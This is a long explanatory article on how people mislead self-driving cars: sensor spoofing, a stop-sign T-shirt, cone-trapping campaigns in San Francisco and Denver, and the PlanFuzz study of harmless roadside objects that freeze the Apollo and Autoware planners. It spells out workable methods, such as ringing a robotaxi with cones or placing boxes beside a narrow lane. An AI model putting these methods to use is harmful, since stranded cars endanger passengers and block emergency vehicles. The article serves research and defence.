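# How people mislead self-driving cars: fake signals, decoy objects, imitated authority, and the defences

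## How a self-driving car decides, and where a person can mislead it

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, to drive with no human at the controls. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Some people have found ways to make these cars stop, turn or overlook a hazard without touching their software, using lasers, stickers, costumes, traffic cones or their own bodies. Whether a trick works depends on how the system interprets what its sensors detect and decides how the car should respond.

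### One approach to a junction

Picture a robotaxi driving up to a junction with a stop sign. A cyclist is crossing, and a van stands near the corner.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a division of labour among sensors in which cameras supply colour and text, such as the word on the sign or the red or green of a traffic light. Because an image is flat, software has to infer distance from it, and anything that alters the light reaching the lens alters the evidence the software uses. LiDAR measures distance directly by sending out infrared laser pulses and timing their reflections. It builds a cloud of points, each with three coordinates, which gives the shape and position of the van even at night. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures speed well and works in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse.

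LiDAR and radar both emit a signal and wait for it to return, so they are open to spoofing, in which the receiver mistakes a false signal for a genuine one. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a security term for a literature review) attributes LiDAR's vulnerability to phantom points to this reliance on returning signals (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). Waymo's current car has sensors with overlapping views. The company's announcement of the design listed 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). The car also has microphones, which Waymo (2026) says help it hear a siren and judge its direction before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

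The car also has to know where it is. A satellite receiver gives an absolute position, and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, keeps updating the estimate when the satellite signal drops out. Software combines the two into a position that is often accurate to within centimetres. Combining them makes a false satellite signal harder to exploit, but not impossible. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in another review with the short title *SoK*, list a published attack that used fake satellite signals against this kind of combined system.

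The perception software then turns this data into a list of detected objects. A neural network draws a box around each object and gives it a label, such as "stop sign", "cyclist" or "van", and a confidence score. The rest of the software works largely from this list. Khan and colleagues call this a critical trust assumption, because each module relies on the output of the one before it, so one wrong entry can pass down the chain and cause a braking error.

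Tracking links the entries from one frame to the next, so a sign the camera has registered for two seconds stays on the list when a single frame misses it. Shen and colleagues used a driving simulator to test three published methods of hiding a stop sign from a camera, in 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. All three did very well against the detector alone, and one hid the sign in over 90% of frames within ten metres. Yet two of them never made the simulated car run the sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The tracker had picked up the sign from further away and kept it on the list. Presumably, tracking would also keep a false object on the list once it had got there.

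Robotaxis compare what they perceive with a detailed stored map of the streets. Waymo treats its map as a "prior", a starting expectation that the sensors can correct, and lists temporary stop signs among the things the onboard computer must handle as they appear. A car can therefore use the map to catch a permanent sign that its cameras missed, but it cannot dismiss a new sign as a prank just because the map lacks it, since a road crew may have put it up an hour earlier.

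The prediction stage then estimates where the cyclist will be in a few seconds, and the planner chooses the car's path and speed. For example, the car may brake to the line, wait for the cyclist to clear, and then go. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that is more blended than the separate stages in textbook diagrams. A fast component combines the sensor data, while a slower vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together) interprets odd scenes, such as a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The blended model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it. According to Waymo, that layer blocks paths that break physical limits or traffic law, or that risk a collision. Stopping at a fake stop sign usually does none of these things,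 so the check offers little protection against tricks meant to make the car stop.

When the software finds no path it rates as safe enough, the car is designed to stop. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes entered a "fail state" and paused for long periods because caution under uncertainty was part of the design. A stopped car seldom hits anything, but it can block other vehicles. In 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way.

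Remote assistance is supposed to shorten such stops. When a car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to a member of staff, who can see its live camera feeds, rewind the footage and view a 3D picture of what the car detects. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of an unusual row of cones, where the question may be which lane they close. Staff can also propose a path. According to Waymo, the car weighs the answer against its own data and stays in control. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that these people are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Practice differs between companies. Senator Markey's office questioned seven of them and found that Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

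Waymo said it had about 70 people on duty worldwide to help its cars, or one for every 43 cars. They can be overloaded even when nobody is trying to deceive the cars. In December 2025 a power outage left traffic signals dark, and so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that responses were delayed. Waymo admitted in a company statement, reproduced by Stanford CIS, that the delays added to the congestion.

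### Deceived perception and rule exploitation

A person can interfere with this chain in two ways. One is deceived perception, in which the car's list of objects is false. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. Other examples are a stop sign that the car reads as a speed limit and a pattern of laser light that it detects as a pedestrian.

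In rule exploitation, the car's list of objects is accurate. The car detects a real traffic cone and follows a sensible rule about cones, but the person who put it there had no right or reason to close the road. People can also block a car with their bodies. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who kept a car from moving by standing in front of it while they pestered the passenger for her number. The car detected a man in its path and did not drive into him, as it should.

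To tell whether a trick caused a perception error or exploited a rule, an engineer can correct the car's list of objects by hand and check what the car would then do. If it would drive normally, the fault was in perception. If it would still do what the trickster wants, the trick exploited a rule, and a sharper camera will not help, because no sensor measures whether a person has the authority to close a lane.

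Of the work up to early 2022 that Shen and colleagues surveyed, more than 86% targeted perception and none examined prediction or planning. These figures reflect researchers' choice of topics more than what happens on the street, where a traffic cone or a person's own body is easier to use than a laser.

Explaining how any trick works means identifying what the car perceived, which rule then applied, and what evidence could have exposed the trick.

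### A stop sign on a T-shirt

Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it. A Waymo came to a complete stop and, CarExpert reports, drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt. Some commenters objected that the car had only stopped for a pedestrian, so Carr repeated the test from the footpath. Hiding the shirt is a better control than moving to the footpath because only the sign disappears while Carr stays in place, so the print is the likely cause. However, a few stops in one man's video are not enough to establish a success rate, and the footage does not show how the software classified him.

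The case is hard to diagnose without that label. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), states that the system took the shirt for a real traffic signal, but the summary is marked as AI-generated and cites no data from the car. According to Carscoops, Carr suspects that the car may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a rotating stop sign. On either account perception was wrong, because there was no real sign and no construction worker. But the list might also have been accurate (a person with a stop sign pictured on his chest), and the planner might have a cautious rule about any stop sign that a person displays. In that case Carr exploited the rule, not an error in perception.

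A self-driving car must stop for a stop sign, or for a worker who holds one up. The evidence that a stop sign printed on a T-shirt isn't real can be inconclusive. The map shows no sign at that spot, but it would not show a temporary one either. LiDAR could establish that the octagon is on a person's torso and has no post, and tracking could establish that it moves, but road workers also walk about with signs. Futurism describes a Waymo that juddered to a halt and did not turn left in front of a construction worker who was giving hand signals while pointing a real stop sign at the car. Software that ignored every stop sign attached to a person would defeat the T-shirt, but it would also send cars through work zones when workers were signalling them to stop. A better test would combine clues about whether the sign is a rigid object in someone's hand and whether anything nearby looks like road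 works.

On balance, the T-shirt narrowly counts as deceived perception, because a picture of a sign is not a sign and the most likely explanations all involve a false entry in the list. If Carr had held up a real sign from a building site, the list would have been correct and the case would have been rule exploitation.

### What an attacker wants, and what it takes

Someone who misleads a self-driving car may have one of four aims. The simplest is to make it stop, as Carr wanted to do. The second is to divert it onto another route or out of its lane. The third is to hide a hazard, so that the car fails to react to a vehicle or a red light. The fourth is to provoke a dangerous manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop for a pedestrian who is not there. Researchers also use two narrower terms for effects on the car's perception. A hiding attack makes the car miss something real, and an appearing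 attack makes it report something that does not exist. These terms do not correspond one-to-one with the four aims, since an appearing attack may stop a car gently or make it brake hard in fast traffic.

Simulation studies now measure these outcomes separately. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts how often a car sits blocked, deviates from its route, leaves the road or collides. It ranks freezing as a low-severity disruption and diversion as high-severity hijacking. That ranking is reasonable for a simulated car on its own, but the harm from a frozen car depends mostly on who is stuck behind it, as with the ambulance in Austin. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a paper on hijacking a car for profit, also favours judging attacks by how the car ends up driving rather than by accuracy on single frames.

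Every trick of this kind needs access to the road or a line of sight to the car. Some attacks also need lasers or radio transmitters that must hit a moving sensor, some need only a printed sheet, and others need no equipment. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and internal parameters. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only some of this. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the system's outward behaviour or has to practise on a substitute model. Shen and colleagues found that 66.7% of the attacks they reviewed assumed white-box knowledge and 9.3% black-box. Khan and colleagues add that the black-box work is largely confined to cameras.

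Companies do not publish the parameters of their perception models, so results from white-box attacks, which rely on those parameters, need some caution as forecasts of what a stranger at the kerb could do. The missing parameters are a smaller obstacle than they sound, though, because an attacker seldom needs to understand the rest of the car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that almost no attack required in-depth knowledge of the whole system or its source code. Rule exploitation requires no knowledge of the model, and an attacker only needs to have watched a few robotaxis behave predictably.

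### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Many published tests used cars with driver assistance, in which a system steers or brakes while a human driver remains responsible. The engineering body SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The 2022 review listed Tesla's Autopilot at this level. A robotaxi operates at level 4, without a driver but only within limits such as a defined service area. Researchers have practical reasons to prefer level 2 cars, since anyone can buy one, while Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle with full self-driving equipment at around $250,000.

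The results do not carry over directly to robotaxis, and could overstate or understate a trick's effect. A sticker that fools a single camera may have less effect on a robotaxi, which can also use LiDAR, tracking and a stored map to interpret the junction. Tricks that aim to stop the car probably have more effect. The driver of a level 2 car can glance at the T-shirt and press the accelerator, but a robotaxi has no driver and must wait for its own software or one of those 70 people. Waymo calls the idea of upgrading driver assistance into full autonomy "a false summit". It has a commercial interest in that view, since its rivals are attempting this, but whichever company is right about the engineering, a robotaxi has no driver to catch its mistakes.

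Fooling one component may not change how the car drives. Only 25.4% of the work in the 2022 review tested any effect on driving, and the share was just 7.4% for camera object detection, the most popular target. A success rate from these studies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts camera frames, complete drives or crashes.

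## Traffic cones that trap robotaxis

There is little doubt about whether a traffic cone has trapped a robotaxi, because the car either stays where it is or drives away. A cone used this way is a decoy object, a real object that someone places to make the car treat the road as closed or occupied. People have put cones on a robotaxi's bonnet and on the road around it. The car stays put in both cases, though probably for different reasons.

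### San Francisco, 2023

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns against cars and for public transport. In early July 2023 it posted a TikTok video showing that a cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi, as Taylor reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023). California's Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could carry paying passengers at all hours. The commission voted 3–1 in their favour in August, and the "coning" continued.

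KIOS's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes one of these raids. Two masked people ran into a street on a hill, put a cone on the bonnet of an empty car and left on electric bikes. The car's side lights started flashing orange and it stopped moving. If all went to plan, it would stay there until somebody removed the cone. The group had done this dozens of times within a few months. Waymo then had about 100 cars on the city's streets at any one time and Cruise had up to 300, so the campaign was more of a nuisance than a threat to the service. The group seems to have meant it as a publicity stunt. One organiser said that a common traffic cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars was a funny image that might catch people's attention.

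Members chose to avoid bus routes and cars with passengers inside, but they considered any other busy street acceptable. Kerr (2023), in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, describes them running into a junction with their cones, seeing people in the car and wishing them a good night. Cruise objected that obstructing its cars "risks creating traffic congestion", which is a fair point even when the car is empty, because the group could not choose who got stuck behind it.

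### Denver, 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and a man soon started attacking its cars. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he would stop in front of a Waymo and surround it with orange cones from the boot of his car "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Then he threw eggs at it. Waymo counted about 30 attacks, and its investigators reported seven of them to the police.

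Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he occasionally left the cones behind when he drove off. Someone else presumably had to move them or find the robotaxi a way through before it could leave.

The Corolla is registered to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo. Tangermann (2026) suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man may resent driverless taxis for that reason. The guess is reasonable, but police have not identified him and nobody has reported his account.

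Unlike Safe Street Rebel, the man in Denver does not appear to have checked for passengers. Jeff Hunley was riding to the Union Station neighbourhood when the man attacked his car, and Hunley filmed the attack on his phone. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which repeats reporting from the New York Times, quotes Hunley as "more shocked than scared". He felt safe inside and doubted that the man had noticed him. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes a worse experience, in which riders had to sit in a stationary car while a group spray-painted its windows. Refusing to move protects the people in front of the car but leaves the passenger within their reach.

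Reports differ on what the Denver attacks cost. Tangermann gives a total of roughly $2,000, and Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy both report about $2,000 "so far". Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, cites the Denver Post for "up to $2,000" to clean the cars, which could be misread as a price per car. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a machine-made summary of a Daily Mail story, gives about $800 per incident, which would come to $5,600 for the seven reported cases alone. The total of about $2,000 is much better supported, since the outlets that reported it drew on the New York Times and the Denver press. It works out at about $67 per attack if it covers all 30, or $286 if it covers only the seven. Waymo also had to take each car out of service for cleaning, but it reported no permanent damage.

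Objects other than cones can also trap robotaxis, even if they don't look official. In May 2026, a child's plastic road sign left eight Waymos stuck on a street in Atlanta, whereas the Denver man had to trap his cars one at a time.

### Why the car stays put

Neither Cruise nor Waymo answered KIOS's questions about why a cone disables their cars. Waymo has since confirmed the number of attacks in Denver and the cost of cleaning, but the mechanism still has to be inferred. Press explanations don't help much. Tangermann writes that the cars' programming treats cones as no-go zones, but later in the same article he writes that the cones obstruct the cameras, which is a different mechanism and would need a different fix.

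A cone on the bonnet probably works as follows:

1. The sensors detect a solid object directly in front of the windscreen, and perception adds it to the list of objects.
2. The planner compares possible paths with that list. Every path forwards runs through the object.
3. Waiting does not help. A pedestrian would eventually walk off, but the cone has no reason to move.
4. Reversing does not help either, because the cone travels with the car and stays at exactly the same distance.
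5. With no acceptable path left, the car falls back on stopping and flashing its lights.

Alternatively, the car may never compare paths, because a self-check detects something touching the bodywork or covering part of a sensor's view and switches off driving altogether. The flashing lights that KIOS describes would fit either explanation.

This makes the bonnet cone hard to classify. If the software places the cone on the road ahead, it is wrong about the cone's position, and the trick has deceived its perception. If it registers a loose object on the car, it is correct, and so is its decision not to drive, since the cone could slide off under a cyclist's wheel. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do so. Better software could recognise the prank and call for help sooner, but someone would still have to lift the cone off.

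The Denver ring is a clearer case of rule exploitation. The Corolla stops in front of the Waymo, which stops behind it as it would for any stationary car. For a few moments the Waymo could still pull out and go round. Then the man sets out cones close to the car, and its perception system correctly detects them. A row of cones normally marks the edge of a closed area, and the gaps between these are presumably too narrow to drive through. Every way out now crosses a closed edge or hits a cone, so the planner rejects them all. A two-tonne car could easily push a plastic cone aside, but the Waymo stays where it is because it follows a rule against doing so.

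The previous section's test, correcting the list by hand, would change nothing here because the cones are real and the car has located them correctly.

Cones can also disable a car by covering its sensors. San Francisco prosecutors charged a man in August 2025 over four attacks on Waymos. In the earliest, on 4 July, he allegedly dived onto the bonnet and put a cone over the LiDAR on the roof, according to SFist's *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged* (2025). A bucket or a coat would presumably have worked as well, because this kind of attack doesn't depend on the car's rules about road closures.

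### Driving into real work zones

Some Waymos would not drive past meaningless cones, while others drove into work zones that crews had closed. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, warned that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction can also be different on freeways.

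In April and May 2026, Waymo's software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Elliot Slade was riding in one of the cars with his fiancée. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance, but the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

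Waymo paused its freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo resumed freeway driving in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*), but the repairs had not solved the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

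California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban covers both driverless testing and paid rides, and it will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

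No one was trying to deceive the cars in these incursions, but as in the Denver attacks, the outcome depended on how much weight the software gives to a few traffic cones and the signs around them.

It is not clear which part of the system failed to recognise the closure. Perception may have missed the cones or signs, or the car may have detected every cone but not recognised that together they closed the lane. The second error would be easy to make if the cones stood far apart, with gaps wide enough for a car. A stricter rule about cones could well prevent that error, but it would not help a car that had not detected the cones.

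### The price of a wrong guess

Even when a car detects the cones correctly, its planner still has to determine whether they mark a genuine closure. If the planner is wrong, the car can drive into a real work zone or stop for cones that a prankster placed.

Some simple arithmetic explains why a cautious designer lets the prankster win. Let *p* be the probability that the closure is genuine, *H* the harm of driving into a genuine one, and *D* the harm of waiting at a fake one. Driving on has an expected cost of *pH*, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The car should therefore drive on only if

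*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If hitting a road worker is a thousand times worse than a pointless delay, the car should wait whenever the chance that the cones are real exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Even a car that was 99% sure the cones were a prank should therefore wait. The ratio of a thousand is only an illustration, but any plausible figure for a freeway will be large.

Genuine cones must also be far more common than fake ones. Stumpf reports that Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million miles a week in late 2026, and the Denver man carried out about 30 attacks in roughly three months. Without other evidence, it is therefore reasonable to program the car to treat a cone as placed for a legitimate reason.

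With the same evidence, changing the threshold for stopping reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold lets the car drive on when it is less sure, so it would escape more rings of cones but also enter more work zones. A lower threshold would keep more cars away from road crews but make each stolen cone more effective at trapping them.

But *H* and *D* both vary with the situation. A car driving towards a lane closure at 65 mph could kill someone, while one leaving a ring of cones at walking pace, with nobody in front of it, would probably only scuff a cone. Waiting also does more harm the longer it lasts, especially if there is a frightened passenger in the back or an ambulance behind. So a company could reasonably use a strict rule on freeways and a more flexible one for a car that has already stopped on a city street.

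Better evidence could reduce both errors at once, and the Denver cars had some. A work zone is usually in place before the car arrives, but in Denver the cones appeared after the car had stopped, and one man took them from the boot of an ordinary Corolla. A car with cameras on every side probably recorded all of this. The sequence is suspicious but isn't proof, because a police officer at a crash scene might also take cones out of a boot and set them around stopped cars, and driving off would then be wrong.

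### Possible remedies

Some American road agencies publish live work-zone data that could give a car evidence beyond its own sensors. The data follows a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, and gives the location and timing of each closure. This could help considerably on freeways, because a car that knew in advance of a closure on Route 101 could avoid that stretch even if its cameras would have misread the cones. The data would need to be prompt and accurate, and crews do not always close the planned lane at the planned time.

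The same data would be much less useful against a decoy. A listed closure is strong evidence that cones are genuine, but a missing entry only weakly suggests that they are fake, because a burst water main or a crash can close a street before anyone updates a database. A car that ignored every unlisted cone would drive into those emergencies. A missing entry should at most trigger a request for a person to check.

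Remote assistance is the most promising way to free a car from the ring of cones. Waymo's staff could rewind the footage, watch the man set out his cones, conclude that he has no authority to close the road and propose a path out. Thirty attacks in three months would hardly add to their workload.

Remote staff may be unable to free a car from a complete ring of cones. The car checks their suggestions against its own data and may still reject every path out, unless the company allows staff to approve a gentle push against a cone. Remote staff also cannot remove a cone from a bonnet. A coordinated campaign would be harder to handle than one man acting alone, because dozens of simultaneous conings could produce the kind of queue that followed the December 2025 power cut.

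The car might also escape by reversing a short way. The Denver method takes time, since the man has to stop, get out, open the boot and carry the cones over. If the road behind is empty, the Waymo could back up a few metres and go round the Corolla before he finishes. This would not work with traffic close behind, and it would be dangerous if the man or a bystander had moved behind the car. Someone who learned that the car reverses away from cones could also use them to make it back up to wherever they wanted it.

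The best compromise for a car trapped in a ring of cones seems to be a slow reverse, approved by a remote worker, while the sensors keep checking for people. Cars approaching a work zone would still follow the strict rule, and a person would decide whether the cones were placed with authority. This would not help a car with a cone on its bonnet.

### What the law counts as harm

Safe Street Rebel's members hid their faces because they did not know whether coning was legal, and three years later the law was still unclear in Denver. Waymo sought charges in the seven cases it had reported. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, decided that criminal charges were not appropriate and called the incidents a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney's office, told the Denver Post that the office saw no crime because the cars had "no damage".

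The office softened its position after the story spread. Jablow told the local news site Denverite that the office was collecting evidence of potential damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find the best legal means "to make this behavior stop". Stumpf's 3 December article still reported no charge.

The main objection is that cleaning costs are damage. An automated summary on HeadTopics attributes this argument to Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, who reportedly said that the losses probably amount to criminal mischief. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property, and the cost of restoring it would be part of that proof. The summary is a weak source for a legal opinion, but the argument is sensible, because "no damage" is a narrow description if the owner has to pay to return the car to service.

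San Francisco's prosecutors had an easier case in 2025 because the man they charged had allegedly damaged property as well as blocking cars. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage and one count below that amount by a person with earlier vandalism convictions. Prosecutors in both cities measured the damage to the car's bodywork and glass. By that measure, a cone that holds a car in the road for an hour without damaging it causes no harm, even if a passenger is inside.

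Waymo can sue instead, as it did twice in July 2024. In one case, it accused a San Francisco resident of slashing tyres on 19 of its cars, at a cost of nearly $22,000. The other was over a collision that it said was deliberate and had caused $46,000 of damage. Waymo asked for punitive damages in both, according to the San Francisco Standard. A claim for $2,000 of egg damage would hardly cover the legal fees, and Waymo would first have to identify the man.

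An obstruction charge would fit the cones better than vandalism, because it concerns the blocked road rather than damage to the car. Under English law, it is an offence to wilfully obstruct a highway without lawful authority or excuse. A more serious offence covers putting something on a road without lawful authority or reasonable cause, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Neither offence requires damage to a car, and both depend partly on whether the person had lawful authority, which the car cannot detect.

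In a 2022 report, Britain's Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend law reform, recommended an aggravated offence for wrongful interference with automated vehicles that causes death or serious injury. The new offences in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deal mainly with companies that mislead regulators or customers, and with people who use a self-driving car without a driver or licensed oversight. Someone who surrounded a robotaxi with cones in London would most likely be charged with an older highway offence.

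## Roadside objects that freeze the planner

In 2017 the artist James Bridle poured a double ring of salt around a car near Mount Parnassus in Greece and called it *Autonomous Trap 001*. The rings imitated road markings, with a dashed line on the outside and a solid line on the inside. Drivers may cross such markings from the dashed side but not from the solid side, so a car that followed them could enter the circle but not leave it.

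Bridle's trap was an artwork, not a test of a self-driving car. In VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle admitted to not having one, and the car in the picture was a research vehicle for a home-made system. The German museum ZKM calls the work satirical on its page *Autonomous Trap 001*. Bridle said the markings would "confuse the car's vision system", but the trap would only work if the car read the lines correctly and then obeyed them without exception. Most planners probably have some way to cross a solid line, because otherwise a car could be stuck behind a broken-down lorry all day.

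Five years later, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that much less than a ring of salt could stop a car running real planning code. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, they searched the planners of two open-source automated driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, for situations in which harmless objects make the car stop. Apollo comes from Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis. The US Department of Transportation has used Autoware in its own vehicles.

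Wan and colleagues call the problem semantic denial of service. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a website unavailable, often by flooding it with requests. The semantic kind makes a planner replace a normal decision with an overcautious one, so that the car stops permanently, brakes in an emergency or gives up a necessary turn or lane change. The program does not crash, and the only symptom is the bad driving decision. The attacker may add only ordinary things that obey traffic rules, such as a box beside the road, a parked bicycle or a car in its own lane. A box in the middle of the lane does not count, since any car should stop for it, and neither does a tight ring of cones like the ones in Denver.

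### Stating what the car ought to do

A tester can recognise a collision easily, but it is harder to say when a car has been too timid. Wan and colleagues solved this with planning invariants, which are statements of what the car must do whenever certain conditions hold. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets limits on the surrounding objects and specifies the behaviour that should follow. For a car following a lane, the invariant is roughly:

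every object nearby is harmless → the car does not stop.

"Harmless" has an exact meaning for each type of object. A stationary object is harmless if no part of it touches the nearest lane, which means every point on its outline satisfies |*l*| > *w*/2, where *l* is the point's sideways distance from the lane's centre and *w* is the lane's width. A pedestrian is harmless if they stay off the road and don't head towards it. Another vehicle is harmless if it follows at a safe distance or keeps to a different lane.

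The team wrote eight invariants based on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. The invariants cover lane following, lane changes, junctions, parking and "lane borrowing", in which a car briefly uses the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle.

Wan and colleagues checked every flaw by hand and reported no false positives, but that result depends on accepting the invariants. The invariant about boxes is hard to dispute, while the one about pedestrians is more debatable because someone standing beside a crossing may be about to use it, and many careful drivers would slow down.

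### How PlanFuzz searches

PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered inputs to other software and checks for misbehaviour. It starts from a moment in a simulated drive and adds objects of random type, size and position within 80 metres of the car. It gives their true positions directly to the planner, so perception errors cannot cause any misbehaviour it finds.

Some of these objects will break the invariant, for example by landing in the lane, so PlanFuzz moves them to a permitted place. If a small change pushes a box into the lane from the left, PlanFuzz moves it across to the right-hand side, which preserves the direction of the change and adds variety. PlanFuzz then gives any moving object a lawful speed and path, runs the planner and checks whether the car stops.

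If the car drives on, PlanFuzz has to judge how close it came to stopping. The planner's output is little help, because it stays at "drive" until it suddenly switches to "stop". PlanFuzz therefore looks inside the code at the comparisons that lead to the stop decision, and adds up a distance for them:

*V* = Σ *C* × *F*

For each comparison, *C* is the number of steps between it and the stop decision. *F* measures how near the comparison is to going the other way. It equals 1 if the code never reaches the comparison. Otherwise, for a comparison that directly controls the decision, it is

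*F* = *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) × *m*/*M*,

where *n*₁ counts the times the code took the branch towards stopping and *n*₂ the times it took the other branch. The smallest difference between the two compared numbers in this run is *m*, and *M* is the largest seen during the search. Comparisons that affect the decision only through the values they pass on get a lower weight.

Suppose the planner compares 2.5 metres of free width with the car's width of 2.1 metres. Moving a box slightly closer might cut the free width to 2.4 metres. The car would still drive on, but *V* would fall, so PlanFuzz would keep that arrangement and vary it further. As in selective breeding, it treats each object as a gene that it can change or swap between arrangements.

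The starting points came from 40 simulated drives. Wan and colleagues count 28,789 starting points in their evaluation but 11,912 in their introduction, without explaining the difference. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours. Replacing the distance measure with random sampling made the search 4.5 times slower on average, mostly because of one difficult flaw; the median slowdown was about twofold. The comparison also favours PlanFuzz somewhat, because it used only starting points from which PlanFuzz had already succeeded.

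### Nine flaws

The search found seven flaws in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Software | Situation | Harmless object | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Stops for good |
| Apollo | Changing lane | A car following behind | Gives up the lane change |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Something in front of that vehicle | Waits for good |
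| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Boxes off the road | Waits for good |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Stops for good |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian walking away | Brakes hard, and may stay stopped |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Waits for good |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Stops for good |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in other lanes | Brakes hard |

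Only one of these looks like a programming mistake. Before borrowing the oncoming lane, Apollo estimates how much of the view each object blocks, but it doesn't reset its measurements between objects. So it can treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one large obstruction.

The other eight come from cautious settings or from misjudging what other road users intend to do. At a four-way stop, for example, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to go. It counts any within five metres of a lane's centre, which can include a riderless bicycle parked on the pavement, so the car waits for that bicycle to move. Apollo can also treat a stopped lorry as part of a queue that will soon move if there is an object in front of it.

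### A lane that is too narrow on paper

Apollo's lane-following flaw comes from the 0.4-metre gap its planner leaves beside stationary objects. To check whether the car fits through its lane, the planner starts with the lane's two edges. For each stationary object on the left, it sets a limit 0.4 metres to the right of the object. If that limit falls inside the lane, it becomes the left edge of the usable space. The planner does the reverse for objects on the right, then compares the remaining width with the car's width, which the code sets at 2.11 metres.

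The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge, the usable width is

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres,

which is less than 2.11. The planner marks the lane as blocked even though it is completely empty. On a single-lane road it has no alternative, so the car stays where it is.

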